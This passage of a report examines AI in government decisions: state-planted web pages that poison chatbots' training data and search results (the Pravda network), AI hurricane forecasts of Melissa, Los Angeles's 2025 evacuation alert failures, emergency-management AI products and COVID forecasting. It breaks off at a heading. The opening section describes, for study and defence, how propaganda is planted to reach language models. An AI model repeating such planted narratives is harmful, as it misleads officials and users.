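A foreign government can influence a model without access to its software by publishing material on the web. Developers may collect that material as training data, or a chatbot may find it later when searching the web for an answer. Planted pages probably have the most influence on obscure subjects, where there are few other sources.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on building a multilingual model, summarises the best-known case. In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe. Investigators later reported that this "Pravda network" published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently more to get them into language models' training data than to reach readers. A 2025 audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives in about a third of their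 responses.

That figure presumably comes from questions chosen to touch on those narratives. If only one in a hundred of a ministry's questions touched on them, the same chatbots would repeat a false narrative in about one answer in 300. The effect on ordinary work could be small, although a desk officer for Ukraine would encounter such answers far more often than a colleague who covers trade. The audit also does not prove that the network caused the errors, since a chatbot could have found the same claims in a Russian official's speech. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one with the network's pages and one without, and comparing the answers.

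Audit results also become outdated quickly. *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024) describes an audit of three chatbots with 28 prompts about Kremlin narratives in October 2023 and again in May 2024. Between the two rounds, Google replaced the model behind its chatbot.

TildeOpen's developers excluded the network from their training data, along with other sites under European Union sanctions. A ministry that buys a finished model cannot exclude sites from its training data, though it can restrict which websites a chatbot searches. Planted stories could still reach the chatbot through official cables, because embassies send home summaries of the local press, and a local paper may have reprinted one. Nothing public suggests that this has happened with StateChat, but it would be hard to notice if the summary left out the newspaper's name.

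### Why bad advice is hard to detect

Suppose a model advises a government to prevent an invasion by threatening its neighbour, and no invasion comes. Either the threat worked, or the neighbour never planned to invade and now has a new reason to arm. The government may wait months for any evidence of which happened, and by then elections, sanctions and other governments' decisions will also have affected the outcome.

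Foreign ministries face too few comparable crises to average over many decisions, which would normally solve part of this problem. Telling an adviser who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time takes about 350 decisions from each by the usual statistical standards, even if everyone agrees which decisions were right. A ministry can more easily score parts of the advice. It can compare summaries with the original cables, ask for dated forecasts (such as whether a rival will recall its ambassador within 30 days), and have experienced diplomats judge the reasoning before anyone knows the result.

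A government department may change models before test results are available. Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* reports that the department dropped Claude after the president ordered the cancellation of Anthropic's contracts, and moved to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The Claude version had data up to June 2025, but the replacement's data ended in May 2024. Unless it was given newer documents, the new model would have lacked the result of the 2024 American presidential election. None of the country tests described above included GPT-4.1, so they give little guidance on how its advice varied by country.

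Several governments may also consult the same model. If it tends to interpret firm language as a bluff, its advice could lead each of two rivals to expect the other to give way, so both would stand firm. Allied foreign ministries that reach the same conclusion may treat their agreement as confirmation when they have all repeated one model's mistake. A simple precaution would be to state in any shared assessment which model helped write it, so that at least one ally can check the conclusion without that model. A shared model could also help by proposing the same compromise to both sides of a dispute.

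## Storm warnings: AI weather models and record hurricanes

Weather services can test AI advice far more thoroughly than foreign ministries can, because they can compare forecasts with the actual weather within days. The US National Hurricane Center first used Google DeepMind's model in the 2025 season, when the model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms about as well as the center's own experts, and often better. AI models have been less reliable at predicting the strength of the most intense storms, which are rare in their training data. A government that plans its warnings, shelters or evacuations for a weaker storm than the one that comes may not discover the mistake until the storm arrives.

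### How the two kinds of forecast work

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and starts from the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each. It uses equations of motion and heat to calculate how every box will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast, which requires a supercomputer.

An AI model learns from examples instead. In training, it receives the state of the atmosphere at a past moment and predicts the state a few hours later, and a program adjusts its settings to reduce the error. After many repetitions over decades of weather data, it can forecast days ahead by using each prediction as the next starting point. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues note in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) that such a model can produce a forecast in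 minutes on a single graphics processor. But forecasters cannot trace how it reaches a forecast. Michael Lowry, a hurricane expert in Miami, says in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that they don't know why a model gets a forecast right or wrong.

AI forecasts still depend on physics-based systems. Most AI models start from an estimate of current weather made by such a system, which combines observations with its own previous forecast. The archives of past weather used to train AI models also come from physics-based systems, because observations from the past 40 years don't cover every point on Earth. A fault in how these systems model physics can therefore carry over into the AI forecast.

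Forecasters usually run either kind of model many times with small variations. They call the set of forecasts an ensemble and estimate the probability of a hurricane as the share of runs that produce one.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves many national weather agencies, runs an AI ensemble alongside its physics-based one. The Hurricane Center, part of the US weather agency NOAA, began using AI in its operations in late June 2025. The center uses models from Google DeepMind, ECMWF and NOAA's National Weather Service, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026) quotes a NOAA question-and-answer piece saying that the center and its partners tested the models thoroughly before using any of them for operational decisions.

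### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa formed over the Caribbean on 21 October 2025, moved slowly for almost a week, and then strengthened very quickly. On 28 October it struck south-western Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane, the highest class. The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026) reports that Melissa's peak winds of 190 mph equalled the Atlantic record. The storm killed 95 people across the region, 45 of them in Jamaica, where it did $8.8 billion of damage.

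Hurricane Melissa's path was hard to predict because its steering winds were weak and the models disagreed. *Hurricane Melissa*, by Magnusson and Prates of ECMWF, describes how ECMWF's two ensembles performed. The official forecasts cited here come mainly from *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, a presentation by Reinhart, a specialist at the National Hurricane Center. The last one comes from the center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 25* (2025).

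| Days before landfall | ECMWF's ensembles | The Hurricane Center's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | Both turned the storm north too early, so it passed too far east | First advisory, 7 days before |
| 5 | Some physics-based runs showed rapid strengthening; the AI ensemble missed it entirely | Category 4, about 145 mph, over western Jamaica; winds at the time were about 45 mph |
| 4 | As above | A major hurricane over western Jamaica, with an error of about 13 miles |
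| 3 | Both still turned north too early and put eastern Jamaica at risk | Category 5 at landfall |
| 1 | Both started from a storm that was much too weak | Near or over Jamaica late that night or early the next day; landfall came around midday |

The physics-based runs that did show rapid strengthening still underestimated Melissa's intensity. Stronger hurricanes have lower central pressure. Melissa's pressure fell to 892 hectopascals (hPa), but no run went below 900.

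Google's model did much better on the path. Reinhart ranks it as comparable to the official forecast or slightly better, and well ahead of every other individual model. On strength, the official forecast had smaller errors than all the models up to four days ahead, so the human forecasters improved on the models, though AI may have helped them. The center explicitly predicted Category 5 while the storm was still Category 1, which it had never done before. Norcross (2026), in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI*, writes that it did so because it had gained confidence in Google's model. The center's own account, Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, credits both AI ensembles and better regional physics-based models.

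No public evidence shows that an AI error weakened the warnings for Melissa. ECMWF's AI ensemble was badly wrong about the storm's strength, but the forecasters used better sources.

### The scores for 2025 and 2026

After each season the Hurricane Center compares every forecast with a reconstruction of what the storm did. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025. The table shows the average errors for the Atlantic, converted from nautical miles and knots to miles and miles per hour. The baseline is a simple statistical forecast based only on how past storms behaved and what the current one is doing.

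| Forecast | Position, 3 days ahead | Position, 5 days ahead | Wind, 3 days ahead | Wind, 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 94 miles | 194 miles | 17 mph | 23 mph |
| Google DeepMind (AI) | 77 | 199 | 17 | 25 |
| ECMWF (physics) | 118 | 201 | 34 | 41 |
| GFS, the US global model (physics) | 148 | 417 | 30 | 37 |
| HAFS-A, a US regional hurricane model (physics) | 123 | 207 | 19 | 25 |
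| HCCA, a weighted blend of models | 101 | 187 | 20 | 25 |
| Baseline | 338 | 493 | 36 | 43 |

ECMWF's physics-based model was barely better than the baseline on wind, so physics alone doesn't explain why some models handle strong storms better than others. A global model, whether physics-based or AI, can blur the small, violent core of a hurricane. The regional model did better because it calculates a smaller area in finer detail.

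ECMWF's AI model had the same weakness. It beat the physics-based version on storm paths in 2025 but had no skill at forecasting strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Google's model was probably better at forecasting strength partly because of its training data. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that the data included 45 years of records of individual cyclones as well as general weather data.

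These averages come from few storms. The five-day figures come from 59 forecasts, many of them made for the same storm a few hours apart, so the small gap between Google's model and the official forecast is weak evidence that one is more accurate. The comparison also leaves out the first two storms of the season, when Google's model was not yet available. The eastern Pacific results support the model's strong showing, since its average five-day position error there was 22% smaller than the official forecast's.

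Only partial results exist for 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by 10 September Google's model had forecast storm paths in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific better than any other publicly available model. In October it correctly forecast from the start that Hurricane Isaias would head towards the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first forecast a path towards Louisiana. DeepMind reported in *Nature* in August that its three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. This is the developer's own estimate, but the Hurricane Center's figures for 2025 are consistent with it.

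### Storms stronger than the training data

A physics-based model can in principle produce a storm that nobody has ever seen, because its equations apply at any wind speed, while an AI model has only the examples it was trained on. Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how much this difference matters in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is possible but too rare to appear in the training data.

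Researchers trained several versions of an AI model called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data, another on data without cyclones of Category 3 or above, and others on data that left out those storms in only one ocean basin. The researchers then tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The version trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast these storms accurately, although its forecasts of everyday global weather were about as good as the others'. The versions trained without strong storms in a single basin had some skill there, evidently because they had learned from storms elsewhere.

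The second result is encouraging for forecasts of future Atlantic hurricanes as strong as Melissa, because Pacific typhoons have matched its winds and a model could learn from them. But archived data may understate a storm's strength. On the day before landfall, Melissa's eye was 10 nautical miles wide, smaller than one square of the grid that many AI models use. After the storm had strengthened, ECMWF's estimate of its central pressure was about 60 hPa too high, despite measurements from aircraft inside it. An AI model that later trains on this estimate will learn from a storm much weaker than the real one.

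Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found signs of this inheritance in a study of 178 cyclones. In 2025, Google's ensemble forecast the storm's location better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare, but it tended to underestimate peak winds. Developers had trained it further on newer, more detailed data, yet its winds stayed close to those of ERA5, the older archive it was first trained on, which is known to understate them.

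### Record heat, cold and wind

Hurricanes are too rare for firm statistics, so researchers also test models on record-breaking local temperatures and winds. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ECMWF's most detailed physics-based forecast, using thousands of record-breaking hot, cold and windy events (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). The AI models underestimated both the frequency and intensity of these events, especially for heat.

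Wessel and colleagues reply that this comparison was unfair. Zhang's team mostly tested AI models that give a single forecast, and developers usually train these to minimise squared error. This training favours the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If a storm has an 80% chance of peaking at 100 mph and a 20% chance of peaking at 180 mph, the model should forecast 116 mph, which matches neither outcome. A single run of a physics-based model simulates one possible outcome, so it can reach 180 mph.

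They therefore compared whole ensembles' forecasts of heat over land in 2022, counting as a record any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. The table shows how many records were hotter than every run in the ensemble, and the ratio of how often records occurred to their forecast probabilities, where 1 is ideal. The "corrected" version is the physics-based ensemble after a statistical adjustment that weather services often apply.

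| Ensemble | Records that every run missed | Records observed ÷ records forecast, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherNext 2 (Google) | 9–17% | about 0.97 |
| WeatherGen (Google) | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |

The AI ensembles were clearly better than the uncorrected physics-based ensemble. A simple correction gave the physics-based ensemble as few misses as the AI ensembles, but made it predict too many records, which the AI ensembles did not do.

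The result also depends on which dataset is treated as the true weather. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational estimates, which contained about 796,000 record cases, while ERA5 contained about 623,000. Only 317,000 appeared in both. When measured against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost their clear lead, and the physics-based ensemble did better on some scores. When measured against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, which are probably the best test, the AI ensembles did better again, but by a smaller margin. They missed 50–52% of station records, while the physics-based ensemble missed 62–63%.

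The reply is convincing for heat, but it doesn't settle the matter for hurricanes. A temperature that breaks London's record may be ordinary in Madrid, so the model's training data already includes such heat, just as the training data for some of Sun's models included strong storms from another ocean. Wessel and colleagues themselves leave open whether AI can forecast tropical cyclones beyond the historical record.

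### How a good average hides a deadly miss

An average gives every forecast the same weight, however many lives depend on it. In the Atlantic in 2025, cases of rapid intensification, in which winds rise by at least 35 mph in 24 hours, made up only about 10% of all forecasts. The following figures are invented but use that share:

| | Wind error in ordinary cases (90%) | Wind error in rapid intensification (10%) | Average error |
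|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 mph | 60 mph | 13.2 mph |
| Model B | 12 mph | 25 mph | 13.3 mph |

Model A performs better on average, but Model B is far safer for a town in the path of a storm like Melissa. Melissa was one of the season's 13 named storms but caused 93 of its 123 direct deaths, according to Reinhart's preliminary figures.

Real models differ as much as the invented ones. *AIFS-TC*, a 2026 study of ways to correct ECMWF's AI model, found that the uncorrected model's average wind error during rapid intensification was 82 mph, compared with 27 mph for Google's model and 23 mph for official forecasts. Global scores dilute such failures further, because cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the map in climate simulations. Chalumeau and colleagues found that two AI models with nearly identical global scores differed noticeably around cyclones. The model with the better overall score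 around cyclones also predicted weaker peak winds in forecasts up to about six days ahead.

AI models can also fail on rare storm paths. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an early Chinese AI model, beat physics-based models on average but did worse than them on unusual sharp turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

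Even a perfect forecast of a hurricane's path and wind would miss part of the danger. Melissa killed 43 people in Haiti, where torrential rain caused landslides and flooding even though the storm's centre never crossed the country. Scores for position or wind speed do not measure how well a model forecasts rain.

### What forecasters and developers can do about it

Hurricane forecasters never rely on one model. In 2026 the Hurricane Center added Google's model to some of its blends, and specialists still decide how far to trust each source. Dan Brown, who runs the center's operations, says individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Blending reduces errors that differ between models but can't remove an error they all share, so a simple average of six forecasts that are all too weak will also be too weak. *AIFS-TC* reports that every system it compared, including the human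 forecasters, underestimated Melissa's peak.

Developers can also train models differently. The AIFS-TC correction cut ECMWF's average error during rapid intensification from 82 to 24 mph, which means much of that failure could be fixed. The KIT (2026) press release on the Zhang study proposes adding simulated extreme events to the training data and combining AI with physics. Simulated storms would fill the gap that Sun and colleagues found, but the AI would also learn any faults in the simulator.

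Google's model is also fast enough to generate 1,000 scenarios for each cyclone. If an outcome has a 1% chance, 50 runs have about a 60% chance of missing it, while 1,000 runs will almost certainly include it. But more runs won't help if the model cannot produce the outcome at all, for example if it cannot make a storm stronger than 160 mph.

The low cost of AI models may help most in countries whose weather services cannot afford a supercomputer. These services could run an AI model themselves, as long as a larger centre supplies the starting data. But they may have no regional hurricane model and few specialists to notice when the AI is wrong. A forecaster who had only ECMWF's AI ensemble for Melissa would have seen no sign of a Category 5 hurricane. These services need an explanation of the AI model's known weaknesses along with its forecasts, and ideally access to a larger centre's official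 forecast.

### What a warning agency should ask to see

Before relying on a model, an agency should ask its developer or an independent tester for more than the average error:

- **Results for rapid intensification alone.** These should show whether the errors lean towards storms that are too weak, and list misses and false alarms separately. The Hurricane Center's usual score, the critical success index, penalises both equally, although a miss will often cost more lives.
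- **The reliability of small probabilities.** The agency needs to know how often the real storm was stronger than every run in the ensemble, and whether events given a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time.
- **Checks against direct measurements.** Aircraft, weather stations and rain gauges can reveal errors that the model shares with the archive it learned from.
- **A test with the strongest storms withheld from training.** This costs the developer an extra round of training, but it is the most direct evidence of what the model will do with an unprecedented storm.
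- **Results for the version the agency will receive.** They should cover its own waters and show whether forecasts arrived on time, which Cangialosi and colleagues say some AI models did not do consistently in 2025. The agency should ask for them again after each update.

It should also ask how many storms each figure is based on, because a flawed model can get a few Category 5 landfalls right by luck.

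## Evacuation orders and damage surveys: Los Angeles in 2025 and the products on sale

A fire or storm forecast protects people only if officials turn it into an order and the order reaches those in danger. In January 2025, both steps failed in Los Angeles County. Residents of western Altadena received evacuation orders many hours after the Eaton fire began, and two days later an alert meant for a few communities went to nearly 10 million people. The official reviews do not attribute either failure to AI, but an AI evacuation tool would depend on the same officials, software and phone networks, and could fail in the same ways.

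### The late orders in Altadena

Six fires started in Los Angeles County between 7 and 9 January, in hurricane-force winds. The two worst, the Eaton and Palisades fires, killed 31 people and destroyed more than 16,000 structures, according to *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), which the county commissioned from the consulting firm McChrystal Group. The county issued 209 evacuation notices for these two fires, so its alert system worked, but the orders for western Altadena came far too late. FireRescue1's *Report criticizes L.A. County wildfire response* notes that all 17 deaths confirmed in the Eaton fire by late January were in areas that received orders many hours after the fire started. Earlier orders would have given everyone more time, though they might not have saved all 17, because some people stay despite an order and others cannot leave without help.

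The review found "no single point of failure". County policies contradicted one another on who could decide to issue a warning or an order. The Office of Emergency Management had 37 full-time employees, about one for every 270,000 residents, and the sheriff's department had more than 900 vacancies. Departments used outdated software that did not share information well. The winds also cut power, which disrupted communications and left officials knowing less about the fires. OPB's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025) reports that outdated alert policies and a lack of resources delayed the warnings.

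McChrystal Group did not set out to investigate anyone or determine legal liability, and it did not estimate in its summary how much each weakness contributed to the delay. Even with a better fire forecast, officials would still have been unsure who had the authority to act on it. Software could have helped modestly by comparing the fire's position with the areas already under orders and flagging any gap, but it would have needed a reliable supply of data during the power cuts.

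### The alert that went to the whole county

The second failure came on 9 January, during the smaller Kenneth fire. Los Angeles County's *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025) says the message was intended only for Calabasas, Agoura Hills and the West Hills part of Los Angeles. The statement calls the message an "evacuation order" in one sentence and a "warning" in the next, and residents can hardly be expected to keep the terms apart if the county does not. In California, an order tells people to leave at once, while a warning tells them to get ready and advises those who need more time to leave early.

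Officials had set the alert correctly for a limited area, according to a congressional report that Insurance Journal (2025) describes. The county used software from Genasys. Danforth, speaking for Genasys, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Technology Wasn't Responsible for Altadena, CA, Wildfire Alert Failures, Company Says* (2025) that officials drew the right area on the map, but the shape somehow disappeared and the system defaulted to the whole county. Genasys issued a temporary fix but had been unable to reproduce the error, and Danforth said it was unclear to him whether the company's software was the cause.

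The congressional report says technology issues at Genasys are "believed" to have caused the false alert, according to ABC News. That is the most likely explanation, but nobody has publicly demonstrated the fault. Engineers also struggle to prove that a fix works when they cannot trigger the error.

Los Angeles County later told Congress that it had cancelled the message and sent a clarification. But CBS News reported that only some residents received a follow-up telling them to disregard the alert, and "echoes" of it reached people outside the fire zones later that day and the next. The report from the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia (2025) also blamed vague wording and a lack of federal standards. Naming the threatened communities in the message is an easy safeguard, because everyone else can then see that it is not for them.

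### Four tests for an evacuation tool

An agency can reproduce most of these problems in an exercise before it relies on an AI tool.

| Failure | How to test for it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Cut the power, sensors or data feed for one district | The screen shows that the district has no data, instead of showing it as safe |
| Wrong area | Delete the boundary after an official has drawn it | The system holds the message, reports the fault and shows how many people it would have reached |
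| Late delivery | Time every step from the first sign of danger to the arrival of a message on test phones | Residents still have enough time to leave |
| Lost trust | Record false alarms, then survey residents and count how many leave after later alerts | The agency learns whether people are starting to ignore its messages |

Holding a message that has no boundary is also dangerous, because nobody is warned while officials fix it, so they need a second way to send it, such as a list of ready-made zones. Loss of trust is the hardest of the four to test, because laboratory tests cannot show how a family that panicked over a false alert on Thursday will respond to a real one on Friday.

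### The rule behind an order

The decision to evacuate can be written as a simple rule:

order an evacuation when p × L > C

Here p is the probability that the disaster reaches the area, L is the loss that moving people would avoid, and C is the expense and harm of moving them. For an evacuation, L consists mainly of deaths and injuries, because the houses will burn whether or not anyone is inside. C includes lost work, hotel bills, traffic accidents and harm to frail patients who are moved in a hurry. Dividing both sides by L gives the threshold, p > C/L.

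Suppose the cost of moving people is 5% of the avoidable loss, L. Officials should then order an evacuation whenever the risk is above 5%. If the true risk is 10%, the expected loss from staying is 0.10L, twice the 0.05L cost of moving people. But if the tool's estimate is 3%, the expected loss from staying appears to be only 0.03L, so officials don't give the order.

If officials faced this situation 100 times, the fire would arrive in about ten cases. Staying every time would cause 10L of harm, and moving everyone every time would cause 5L, so the tool's error doubles the harm. But in the other 90 cases the fire doesn't arrive, and the decision to stay looks correct.

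An agency therefore can't learn much about such a tool from a short record of success. The chance that 20 occasions in a row pass without a disaster is 54% if the risk each time really is 3%, and still 12% if it is 10%. To check the tool's calibration, an agency would probably need to pool records from several counties.

A tool that reported 6% in the example would also be badly wrong, but officials would still give the order. Accuracy therefore matters most near the threshold, and a seller's average score may be a poor guide to how the tool performs there. Errors can also come from the wind forecasts that fire forecasts depend on, which have the same difficulty with extremes as the storm forecasts described earlier.

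Waiting gives officials better information but leaves residents less time. On the same 100 occasions, officials who wait until the fire is close might be able to rule out 85. They would then order 15 evacuations, including all ten for real disasters, at a cost of 0.75L. If half the loss is still avoidable by then, the disasters add 5L in losses, for a total of 5.75L, which is worse than moving everyone early. If four-fifths is still avoidable, the total is only 2.75L, and waiting is better. The right choice therefore depends on where the fire is going and how fast the roads can clear.

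False alarms can also raise C if they make people slower to leave next time. Officials may reasonably allow for this, but doing so is partly a judgement about how much risk to accept, as is setting the threshold for a target list. A tool should therefore show the probability and the threshold separately, so that the people responsible for the order can see both and change the threshold.

### What companies sell to emergency managers

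The RAND study by Jensen and colleagues, published in August 2026, is the fullest survey of the AI products on sale for this work. It divides emergency management into 45 task areas: 20 in response, 16 in recovery and nine in preparedness. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the researchers found 1,892 candidate products by searching the web, company databases and lists of conference exhibitors, and by asking experts. They then removed duplicates, products without confirmed AI, products no longer on sale and companies based outside the United States, which left 1,179 products from 717 companies.

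A language model gathered details of each product from the web, and another company's model checked them. Seven analysts then reviewed a random sample of 240 products and, for each feature, judged at least 90% of the entries to be consistent with the evidence. But they worked from the web pages the models had found, so their review mainly shows that the models read the sellers' claims correctly, not that the claims are true. The filtering was also imperfect, since one of the study's examples is a drone from DJI, which is based in China.

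Jensen and colleagues associate 53% of the products with response, 36% with recovery and 12% with preparedness. The table lists the number of products for each of the tasks closest to an evacuation. One product can appear in several rows.

| Task area | Products | What the AI mostly does |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring hazards and sharing information | 516 | Searches images, sensor readings and news for signs of danger |
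| Public information and alerts | 131 | Detects threats, and drafts and translates messages |
| Evacuation and transport | 59 | Predicts traffic and plans routes |
| Deciding on protective action | 37 | Predicts how a fire or flood will spread |

Only 37 products, about 3% of the total, help officials decide whether, where and when people should leave or take shelter. Far more products supply information than help anyone act on it. In most mass-notification products, AI helps to assess risks, but fixed rules control how the message is delivered. Buying an AI alert product therefore might not have improved the step that failed on 9 January. The study lists Genasys as a seller of alert, evacuation-zone and traffic-prediction products, but no review suggests that AI played any part in the false alert.

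Many of these products could also fail during a disaster. About 78% need a continuous internet connection, 11% can tolerate short interruptions, and only 10% work fully offline. Even an office with a good connection may lose access to a product if the seller's servers fail. Fires often spread at night, but 68% of the companies do not advertise round-the-clock technical help.

### The evidence that sellers offer

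Sellers mostly offer evidence that other customers use their products. Jensen and colleagues found documented use at several sites for 47% of products and worldwide use for another 27%. They warn that use is not evidence of performance. If an evacuation tool ran in 50 towns for years without a serious fire in any of them, nobody would know whether it works.

About 60% of the companies publish some evidence of how they manage security risks, such as a certificate. This may reassure a buyer who worries about hackers, but it doesn't show whether a fire forecast is accurate. For fewer than 1% of the products, the company claims to follow one of the two main standards for governing AI. Even that would show only that the company has certain procedures. RAND did not test any of the products, so its count doesn't show which ones work.

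A buyer would learn more from a dated record of every forecast the tool made and what then happened, including the fires it missed. A buyer could also ask for a replay of a past disaster in which the tool receives only the information available at each hour. Few small counties could arrange this alone. Jensen and colleagues propose a national clearinghouse to evaluate products independently and run pilots. This seems the most practical of their recommendations because one good test could serve thousands of offices. Purchasing rules could then require sellers to take part.

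### What emergency managers report

Emergency managers described their difficulties in interviews and workshops run by Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, which the RAND team attended. Their accounts matched earlier research, in which the main obstacles were a lack of money and skilled staff. State agencies also worried about privacy, security and whether new tools would work with their existing ones.

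The figures come mainly from a 2025 survey by Argonne National Laboratory, which Jensen and colleagues cite. Of the eight technologies in the survey, offices were least likely to have AI. Among local offices in rural areas, suburbs, counties and places with fewer than 50,000 people, 39% said they could not get it. Offices serving more than 500,000 people were over twice as likely to have access as those serving fewer than 50,000. Only 3% of state offices supplied AI tools to local or tribal offices.

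These numbers are already old for a fast-moving field, and they probably understate how much AI is in use. Companies are adding AI features to mapping and notification software that offices have used for years, and some respondents did not know whether they had access to AI. An office that receives a new feature in a routine update may never test it, because nobody decided to buy it.

Many small emergency management offices have one full-time employee or none. A tool that saves time would help them most, but they are also the least able to check its output. The McChrystal review found Los Angeles County's office understaffed even with 37 employees, far more than most small offices have.

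### Grading damage from the air

Once the immediate danger has passed, officials must decide where to send searchers, supplies and repair crews. Damage-assessment software can help them by working through aerial pictures:

1. Satellites, aircraft or drones photograph the area.
2. The software finds the buildings and looks for signs of damage, sometimes by comparing the pictures with older ones.
3. It assigns each building a grade, from undamaged to destroyed.
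4. Officials receive a map or a count of damaged buildings in each district.

The main benefit is speed. A person who spent two minutes on each of the 16,000 structures destroyed in the Eaton and Palisades fires would need more than 530 hours, not counting buildings that survived. Satellites cover larger areas than drones but in less detail. Jensen and colleagues note that products that work during a disaster usually remain useful in the recovery, but recovery products often don't work during the disaster, because some need safe access to interiors or data that nobody has collected yet.

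Some damage also isn't visible from above. A flood can ruin every room in a house while the roof looks untouched, so the software may grade the house as undamaged. Better software would not fully solve this, because the picture doesn't show the damage inside.

Inspectors can find such errors only if they also visit buildings that the software marked as undamaged. Suppose it marks 5,000 buildings as undamaged, and inspectors visit 100 of them at random and find four that are badly damaged. That suggests the software missed about 200 badly damaged buildings in total, and each miss may leave a family without help.

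### How unequal coverage misdirects help

Software that grades every picture well can still lead responders to send help to the wrong place if some districts have fewer pictures. In the following invented example, the software finds 80% of the damaged homes that drones photograph and never marks an undamaged home as damaged.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Homes actually damaged | 200 | 400 |
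| Share of homes photographed | 90% | 30% |
| Damaged homes on the map | 144 | 96 |
| Damaged homes as a share of those photographed | 16% | 32% |

District B has twice as much damage as District A, but the map shows more in A. An agency that divided 30 repair crews according to the map would send 18 to A and 12 to B. If it divided them by actual damage, it would send 10 to A and 20 to B.

The last row allows a partial correction. If the agency applies each district's rate to all its homes, it estimates 160 damaged homes in A and 320 in B, which restores the correct ratio. But this works only if the photographed homes resemble the others. If the drones followed the main roads and the worst damage was on the hillsides, the estimate for B would still be too low.

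The estimates can also be wrong if the software is less accurate in some districts than in others. Suppose District B has a type of building that was rare in the training data, and the software finds only half of the damaged ones there. The estimate for B then falls from 320 to 200, even after the correction for missing pictures. The agency therefore needs to check the software's accuracy in each district.

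Reports from residents can mislead in the same way. Some of the products in the RAND study search social media for signs of an emergency, and they will find more in places where people have power, a phone signal and the habit of posting. People in the worst-hit neighbourhood may post the least. If officials treat the number of posts as a measure of need, they will send help to areas where people can still post. Crews there will then record more damage, which can push those areas further up the next list.

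An agency can reduce this risk by marking unsurveyed areas as unknown on the map, in a different colour from undamaged ones. It can also compare the number of reports from each district with the number it would normally expect, and send a drone or patrol first to any district with unusually few reports.

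## Epidemics: forecasting COVID-19 and choosing whom to test

Like damage maps, epidemic statistics have gaps, because they include only the infections that somebody tested for and reported. Health agencies use software to forecast how many people will need care in the coming weeks and to decide who should get scarce tests. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American forecasts of deaths were fairly reliable on average, but forecasts of cases often failed when infections began to rise, which is when hospitals and governments had to plan. Greece used a program to choose which travellers to test at the border, and could find the program's mistakes much faster because the test results showed within days where its estimates were wrong.

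The published evaluations of these tools measure how accurate the tools were or how many infections they found. The evaluations do not track what officials then decided, so they contain no proven case of an AI error causing deaths.

### How the Forecast Hub combined its models

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. By May 2022 it had collected over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Some models simulated how the virus spreads, while others, including machine-learning programs, extended patterns in past data.

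For each state and week, a team forecast deaths by submitting 23 numbers, each with a stated chance that the true figure would fall below it. The numbers at 2.5% and 97.5% mark the ends of a 95% range, which should contain the true figure 95 times out of 100. From July 2020, the hub combined the teams' forecasts by taking the median, or middle value, at each of the 23 probability levels.

Using the median keeps one extreme model from distorting the combined forecast. If five teams put the upper end of the range at 500, 550, 600, 700 and 5,000 deaths, the average is 1,470 but the median is 600. But the hub would also have ignored the fifth team if it had been the only one to correctly predict a wave.

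Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, explain how the hub scored a range:

score = width of the range + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the true number fell outside it

Here α is the chance the forecaster gave to a miss, and a lower score is better. For a 50% range, α is 0.5, so each death by which the true number misses the range adds four points. If the range was 40 to 60 deaths and the true number was 30, the score is 20 + 4 × 10 = 60. A wider range of 25 to 65 would have scored only 40. If the true number had been 50, the narrow range would have scored 20 and the wide one 40. Forecasters therefore do best by stating as much uncertainty as they have. The hub's main measure, the weighted interval score, combines the scores for all of a forecast's ranges.

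### How often the ranges held the true number

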